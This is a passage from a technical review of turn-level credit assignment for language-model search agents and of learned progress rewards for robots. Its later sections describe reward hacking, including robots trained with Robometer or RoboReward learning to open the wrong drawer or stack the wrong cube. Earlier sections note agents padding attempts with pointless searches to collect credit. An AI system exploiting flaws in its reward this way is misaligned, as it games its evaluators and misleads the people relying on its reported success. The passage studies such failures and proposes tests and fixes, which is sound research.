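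Tao and colleagues also varied parts of the method on the smaller model, with one training run per setting. As they increased the weight of the turn credit, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6 to 35.6 and then fell to 31.1, slightly above the 30.0 of outcome-only training. Looking further ahead also helped at first, but the longest horizon they tried gave an accuracy of 28.9, worse than outcome-only training. They suggest that such a long window credits turns for later progress that those turns did little to cause.

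The method relies on the task having a short correct answer. As they acknowledge, the probability of one particular output may be a poor measure of progress on a program that spans several files or an open-ended request.

### What telescoping protects when each turn gets its own credit

Tao and colleagues argue that redundant turns cannot inflate the basic credit because it telescopes. This argument applies to the total for an attempt, but TRACE and ΔBelief-RL credit each turn with its own score change or with the changes over a short window, so the cancellation may not protect them.

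Consider first an algorithm that credits each turn with everything that follows. Let R be the outcome reward, V_k the score before the turn and V_T the score at the end. With γ = 1, the turn's credit is

R + V_T − V_k.

V_k is already fixed when the agent acts, so only the outcome reward R and the final score affect which actions training favours. The scores in between cancel in the telescoping sum, so the agent gains nothing by chasing them, but they also give no guidance about which action to prefer. If the designer also sets the final score to zero, as policy invariance requires, only R remains.

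Methods that credit a turn only with its own change in score, V_(k+1) − V_k, get their guidance by ignoring later changes. They treat the score as if γ were 0, which also worked for the painting agents of SPIRAL++. Suppose that a turn lowers the score by 1 but allows the next turn to raise it by 3. The first turn would get 2 with full credit for later changes, but it gets −1 for its own change alone, so training discourages a move that the agent should make. The invariance theorem does not cover these methods, because it assumes an agent that maximises its whole return.

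The individual changes, rather than their sum, still give some protection against padding and loops. An empty turn leaves the score unchanged and earns 0. A loop needs a step that lowers the score, and that step immediately gets negative credit, so the agent has no reason to take it just to raise the score again later.

Normalisation can stop a gain and a later loss from cancelling. ΔBelief-RL divides each turn's reward by the standard deviation at that turn. Leaving clipping aside, suppose an agent gains 1 at turn 3, where the standard deviation is 0.5, and loses 1 at turn 4, where it is 2. If the group averages are 0, the credits are +2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of 0. TRACE avoids this because it doesn't normalise the turn credit.

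TRACE's window instead gives the agent a small incentive to add pointless searches before a discovery. With TRACE's settings, 41 percent of the credit for a jump in the score goes to the turn that caused it, 33 percent to the turn before and 26 percent to the turn before that, except near the end of an attempt. If the agent finds the decisive page on its first turn, the other 59 percent is not assigned to any turn. If it makes two pointless searches first, those searches receive it, because the window credits earlier turns whether or not they helped. Tao and colleagues accept the loss of exact telescoping in order to credit useful searches. They also found that attempts grew longer faster under TRACE than under GRPO early in training. Accuracy rose at the same time, so much of the added length was probably useful work.

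One of their comparisons suggests that telescoping was not the main source of the gains. They trained the smaller model with three kinds of turn credit, and outcome-only training scored 30.0 on the same benchmark:

| Turn credit | Telescopes? | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in ℓ | Yes | 32.4 |
| Rise in ℓ divided by the remaining gap | No | 34.6 |
| Log-ratio | Yes | 35.5 |

The version that doesn't telescope beat one that does by 2.2 points, and the log-ratio version beat the non-telescoping one by only 0.9. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences are only weak evidence that scaling by the remaining gap is the more important factor.

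The placement of the outcome reward also affects whether it can offset errors in the score. TRACE and ΔBelief-RL add the outcome reward to the credit of every turn, so a turn that raises the score in a failed attempt can still end up with negative credit. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence over several turns, rewards each intermediate turn with the score change and puts the reward for the final answer on the last turn only, without passing later rewards back. On that description, the score change is the only reward for intermediate turns, so nothing offsets the score's errors there.

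### A frozen scorer or the agent itself

TRACE scores transcripts with a frozen model, while ΔBelief-RL scores them with the agent it is training. The choice of model affects what the score measures and how it can go wrong.

An agent that scores itself needs no second model, and its score reflects what that particular agent can use. For example, a question is useful only while the agent doesn't know the answer. But every training update also changes the scorer, so the same transcript may earn a different reward later. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a common precaution in IGPO, an earlier method of this kind. IGPO treats the score as a fixed number when computing an update, so the update cannot raise the reward directly by adjusting the probabilities behind it. The agent and the scorer still share weights, so an update made for other reasons can shift the scores. A reward based on the change in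 log-probability stays the same if the update makes the right answer more likely by the same factor after every turn, but changes if the factor differs between turns.

*CIGPO* avoids this drift by scoring with a frozen model. This also makes the scores reproducible, and the training algorithm already needs a frozen model to keep the agent from straying too far from its starting point. However, any error in the scorer remains throughout training, so the agent has all that time to find it. As the agent improves, it may also produce transcripts unlike those the frozen model can score accurately.

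The second problem did not show up in TRACE's experiments. Accuracy was 35.6 percent with the starting model as the scorer and 36.1 percent with a copy from 200 training steps later, so a somewhat better-trained scorer made little difference. But both copies stayed frozen during the run, so the experiments did not test a scorer that changes along with the agent. ΔBelief-RL includes a comparison with a slowly updated copy, but that version also let large negative rewards through, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the scorer.

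The two designs share another weakness, which freezing the scorer does not remove. The transcript contains the agent's own words, which affect the probability of the answer. An agent could in principle list many candidate answers in a search query and so make the right one more likely without finding any evidence for it. In one failed attempt in TRACE, the agent's words had the opposite effect. The agent looked for a phrase from its own earlier query, found the echo of that query, and mistook it for a second candidate. The frozen model's value for the transcript fell by 4.83, although no document had contradicted the right answer.

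*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reduces this problem by splitting the work between two models, a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that writes an answer from it. After every search, the generator answers the question from the evidence so far, and the searcher's reward is the change in that answer's score. The score depends on what another model can answer from the evidence, rather than on a probability. This method requires the generator to write an extra answer per turn, while computing a probability takes only a single pass through the network.

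*LOTAPO* (2026) also uses the agent itself for scoring but compares different transcripts. After the search ends, it replaces one turn and its results with a deletion mark and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. This can give different credit from a running score. Suppose two searches return the same decisive fact, which raises the log-probability by 2. A running score gives 2 to the first search and 0 to the second. Deletion gives 0 to both, because the remaining search still supplies the fact. If the agent needs both searches to work out the answer, the running score gives 0 to the first and 2 to the second, while deletion gives 2 to each. Deletion therefore credits a search whose value only appears later, without the window that TRACE needs to do so, but it gives no credit for a fact that the agent found twice.

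## Score changes as progress rewards for robots

A program can compare a language model's answer with the right one, but it usually can't check whether a robot has folded a towel. Designers of robot rewards therefore often use a progress model both to guide the robot during the task and to decide whether it has succeeded. Potential-based shaping protects only against errors in the guidance.

### Robo-Dopamine

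In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine a progress model with the potential-based formula. The model takes a task description, pictures of the start and of the finished task, and "before" and "after" images from several cameras. It outputs a "hop" H, which measures a change in progress relative to the largest change possible in that direction. If progress is p before and q after,

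H = (q − p)/(1 − p) for a gain, and H = (q − p)/p for a loss.

Gains use the same scale as VLAC's labels, so going from 0.2 to 0.6 gives 0.5. Going back to 0.2 gives −0.67 instead of VLAC's −1, because the robot loses two thirds of its progress. Hops lie between −1 and 1, and applying them one after another always gives a progress value between 0 and 1.

To create the training labels, people marked the frames that divide each expert demonstration into subtasks. Every subtask gets an equal share of the progress, however long it takes, and progress rises steadily within it. Pairs of frames in reverse order provide the examples of lost progress. The training set has 35 million pairs from about 3,400 hours of video and more than 100,000 demonstrations. About 60 percent of the raw samples show real robots, 26 percent show people and 13 percent come from simulators. Tan, Chen and colleagues balanced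 the pairs so that large losses of progress appear as often as small gains, and added pairs with almost no change, labelled 0.

A program then estimates the current progress Φ in three ways and averages the results. The first estimate updates the previous value with the latest hop. The second is the hop from the starting picture to the current one. The third is 1 plus the hop from the finished picture to the current one, and that hop is zero or negative.

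The averaging matters because the hops around a loop may not cancel. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two positions that both have a true progress of 0.5, and the model outputs +0.3 on the way out and −0.1 on the way back. The first estimate alone would settle into a cycle between 0.73 and 0.81. If the other two estimates stay at 0.5, the average moves only between 0.50 and 0.55.

The reward for each step is

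r = r_gold + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where r_gold, the success reward, is 1 if Φ(s') is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

### What the robots learned

On eight real tasks, such as inserting a block and zipping a bag, robots reached an average success rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for robots given only a sparse reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues describe this as a rise from near zero to 95 percent within about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. In their results table, however, the 150 is the number of attempts needed to reach 80 percent of the final success rate, which would be about 76 percent.

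They also stress that a new task needs only one demonstration, but that count covers only the progress model. The robot's policy started from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person stepped in during training to correct unsafe actions. Those corrections probably also kept the robot out of some strange states where the progress model would have been wrong.

On ten simulated tasks, shaping cut the number of attempts from 560 to 395, while the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0 percent with shaping and 79.9 percent without. This is what one would expect if shaping speeds up learning without changing the best policy.

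Tan, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method on three of the real tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Progress from successive hops only | 70.0% |
| Progress from the starting picture only | 65.7% |
| Progress from the finished picture only | 62.5% |
| No demonstration of the new task for the progress model | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

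In the last row, robots without the potential-based form reached states that were good enough and stayed there. Tan, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the plain score change, Φ(s') − Φ(s), because under discounting it also rewards the level of progress. But the plain score change alone gives a robot no reason to wait at 0.9, just as it gave the agent on the grid no reason to wait beside the goal.

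A plain score change can still discourage a risky last move. Suppose a robot holds a peg at the rim of a hole, where Φ = 0.9. Inserting the peg raises Φ to 1, while a failed try drops it and ends the attempt at Φ = 0. If the score change is the whole reward, trying gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, so the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Adding a success reward of 1 lowers that threshold to 45 percent, and with the success reward alone, the robot should try if it has any chance of success.

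Tan, Chen and colleagues do not say whether the weakened version kept the success reward. The 43.7-point drop is good evidence that their complete reward works better than the weakened version, but we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the missing γ.

### Does the invariance claim hold?

The discount is correct for potential-based shaping because the γ inside the formula's difference is the same γ the robots use to discount later rewards. It was 0.98 in the real experiments.

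The proof assumes that episodes never end, but real attempts do, and the formula doesn't set the last potential to zero, so γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return. This does little harm after a success, because Φ is then at least 0.95 and the leftover term nearly doubles the success reward. At a time limit, it can change the best policy. If the robot with the peg has ten steps left, waiting at the rim is better than trying unless the chance of success is above 37 percent, and with 100 steps left the threshold is 6 percent. The leftover term would cancel at a time limit if the learning algorithm added an estimate of the reward still to come.

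The progress value also depends on the path, because each estimate builds on the previous one. Two robots in the same position can therefore have different values. This is acceptable for the shaping term, as it was for potentials that count subgoals. It can even help, since progress may depend on whether the robot has undone a subgoal, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But the current images don't show which value applies, so if the policy receives only those images, the same move will seem to earn different rewards.

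Path dependence causes more harm in the success reward, which is not a difference and so never cancels. If a robot's running value has drifted upward, it can cross 0.95 and the robot can receive a reward of 1 in a position where another robot would get nothing.

The largest gap in the claim is that shaping can't correct a faulty task reward. Here the task reward comes from the progress model itself, so a pose that only looks finished earns a reward of 1. In a separate test on 180 real attempts at three tasks, the larger version of the model correctly sorted 92.8 percent into successes, partial successes and failures. That is accurate enough to be useful, and the high success rates suggest that the robots did not exploit the remaining errors much. A robot that practises longer or without human corrections might exploit them more.

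*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in a way that fits the theorem better. It adds the formula's value to the environment's reward and sets the potential of end states to zero.

### Weighting by agreement

Tan, Chen and colleagues recognise that a robot will reach states unlike the training data, where the model may report false progress. Their optional defence compares the estimate from the starting picture, F, with the one from the finished picture, B. In familiar states the two should be close. The program divides their difference by their average to get a relative disagreement D, and computes a weight

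w = e^(−αD²).

When w is near 1, the new progress value is the average of the incremental estimate and the mean of F and B. When w is near 0, the program keeps the old value.

In the simulated experiments, α was 20. If F = 0.3 and B = 0.9, then D = 1 and the weight is practically zero, so the update has no effect. If F = 0.50 and B = 0.54, the weight is 0.89.

Because D is relative, the same gap between estimates lowers the weight less as progress rises. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.10 give a weight of about 0.0001, while 0.85 and 0.90 give 0.94. Tan, Chen and colleagues chose this to make early guidance precise. It also makes the filter most lenient near 0.95, where a false estimate can trigger the success reward.

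Weighting by agreement still leaves two kinds of error. Both estimates come from the same model, so they can agree on a wrong answer. And if a robot with a progress score of 0.8 drops an object and ends up in an unfamiliar state, the program may keep the score at 0.8 instead of lowering it. The ablations support averaging several estimates, but none tests the agreement weight separately, so its effect is unknown.

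### Lowering the score on the agent's own attempts

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps training the progress model while the robot learns. The model predicts a range of possible progress values from the first, current and goal images. The only reward at each step is the mean of that range minus a penalty for its width, so the robot is rewarded for its level of progress.

A model trained only on experts may overrate the states an unskilled robot reaches. Ayalew and colleagues therefore regularly take images from the robot's recent attempts and train the model to output 0.9 times its current prediction for them. They call this push-back. At the same time, they retrain the model on expert videos so that expert states keep their scores. The robot can then raise its reward only by becoming more like the experts, much as the painting agents had to score well on a discriminator.

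They tested it on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Push-back helped most with opening a door and using a hammer. For opening a drawer and reaching a point, the version without push-back already beat all the competing methods.

Push-back lowers the scores of good behaviour as well as bad. Once the robot moves like an expert, the model receives nearly identical images with conflicting targets. On the reaching task, agents did very well after a tenth of the training and then got worse. The decline was milder without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect the model had begun to penalise the robot for behaving correctly.

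*ProgAgent*, by Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), uses a harsher version that pulls predictions for the robot's own states toward zero, with high uncertainty. It also rewards the change γΦ(s') − Φ(s) instead of the level of predicted progress, and claims policy invariance. But this change is the whole reward, so there is no separate task reward whose best policy it could preserve. In an episode that ends, the agent is rewarded for the discounted progress predicted at the last state, including the model's errors there. The robot may still learn from these end states, or because its algorithm acts on short-term changes, but the policy invariance theorem is not evidence that it learns the right thing.

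### Ignoring uncertain matches

*RARM*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), needs one successful demonstration of the task. A program cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and labels each with its position, from 0 to 1. As the robot works, a comparison model finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier accepted match, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for a strong match comes from comparing the demonstration with itself.

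This reward counts only record highs in the score, like the safer gains-only rule described earlier, but each record earns 1 regardless of the size of the increase. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight small advances earns eight times as much as one jump. The rule therefore favours following the demonstration closely, and it is not potential-based.

Yang, Wang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. They applied the new-record rule to several progress models and measured how much reward the failure earned relative to the success:

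| Model | Reward for failure ÷ reward for success |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| RARM without the confidence threshold | about 1.89 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |

The failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one without the threshold, and still half as much with it. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, and most of these models normally use other reward rules.

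The training results are more convincing. After 90 practice attempts on a real two-armed robot, the policy trained with RARM folded clothes in 25 of 30 tests, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a plain success reward. When the task was handing an object from one arm to the other, RARM succeeded in 23 of 30 tests, the success reward in 14, and Robometer, a dense reward whose progress estimates were unreliable, in only 5.

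A confidence threshold can't reject an error that the model makes confidently. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that images may not reveal things such as contact forces and grasp stability, and they expect trouble with repeated stages that look alike. The threshold can also deny reward for correct behaviour, since a robot that finds a different valid way to do the task may match no clip.

### Training on failures

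The other defences try to limit the damage when a model meets an unfamiliar failure. Training on failures makes them less unfamiliar.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) started with mostly successful videos and created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil or cutting it off before the end. It also used real attempts from robot evaluations. Its model grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5, and the robot receives this grade once, as a score level rather than a change in score. In three simulated tasks, models with more accurate grades produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The relabelled and shortened videos still contain only competent movement, so they can't teach the model what a slipping grasp looks like.

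*Robometer*, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), trains on real failures without giving each frame a progress label. The model learns progress values from expert videos and also learns to pick the better of two attempts, such as a success over a failure. The training set has more than a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot.

They measured the contribution of each part on videos from unfamiliar settings. Kendall's τ measures how well the model ranks failed, partial and successful attempts, with 1 for a perfect ranking:

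| Training | Order correlation on successes | Kendall's τ | Gap between success and failure scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking of attempts improved greatly, while results on the usual test on successful videos barely changed. In one real task, putting a bowl on a table, about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer raised a robot's success rate from 20 to 85 percent. Practice with RoboReward raised it to 55 percent.

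Comparing whole attempts doesn't show the model when progress was lost, which is consistent with Robometer's poor detection of setbacks in the benchmark described earlier. Nie and colleagues address this by marking events within real attempts. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the model must score the moments after the drop below the moment before it, but nobody has to specify by how much.

On three precise insertion tasks with real robots, Event2Reward reached an average success rate of 60.0 percent after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8 percent for Robometer and 23.3 percent for the success reward alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 percent, respectively. Event2Reward depends on people and a language model noticing the setback in the video, so it also misses failures that a camera doesn't show.

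### Robots that raised the score on the wrong object

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues documented one exploit while comparing RoboReward with Robometer. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object. That grade ended the attempt early as a supposed success and reinforced the mistake. Robometer did better in that test, but researchers later found the same weakness in it.

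Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet in which the upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt and the instruction, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. A simulator recorded which drawer had moved. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts, and in 14.1 percent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. These are the changes after training, in percentage points:

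| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer still opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent before training and 10.0 percent after training on true completion.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby. In one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements it eliminated the error.

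Training made wrong-drawer attempts more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower on average than successes. Before training, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts together. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the original policy. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Most attempts failed with low scores, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts.

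The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The success rate was rising, and a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. When the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts, the figure was 54 percent, barely better than chance. So the link Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success has a limit, because a model can be accurate on average while failing on the one kind of mistake that training will make more common.

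These rewards were all score levels, but rewarding undiscounted changes in the same scores would have favoured the same attempts. The closest documented case with a score-change reward is the weakened version of Robo-Dopamine, whose robots stopped at states that were good enough. The reward formula could explain that behaviour even if every progress value was right.

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that needs no training. They run the original policy, label its attempts, and check whether wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they would replace. The test correctly predicted the results of all nine main experiments, seven of them in advance. For training in simulation, they also found a fix. After each attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the images again, and scores the new images with Robometer.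 Opening the upper drawer then earns little reward. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.9.

Independent tests of this kind are rare. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, reports that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops matching how well it does the task. Claims of robustness mostly come from each model's own designers. The survey suggests that a trained robot also be scored by a panel of models that were not used in its training. This would expose errors that only one model makes, but Robometer and RoboReward share the wrong-drawer error. RoboReward gave wrong-drawer attempts and successes the same average score, 0.95, so a robot that had learned the mistake from Robometer could also score well on RoboReward.
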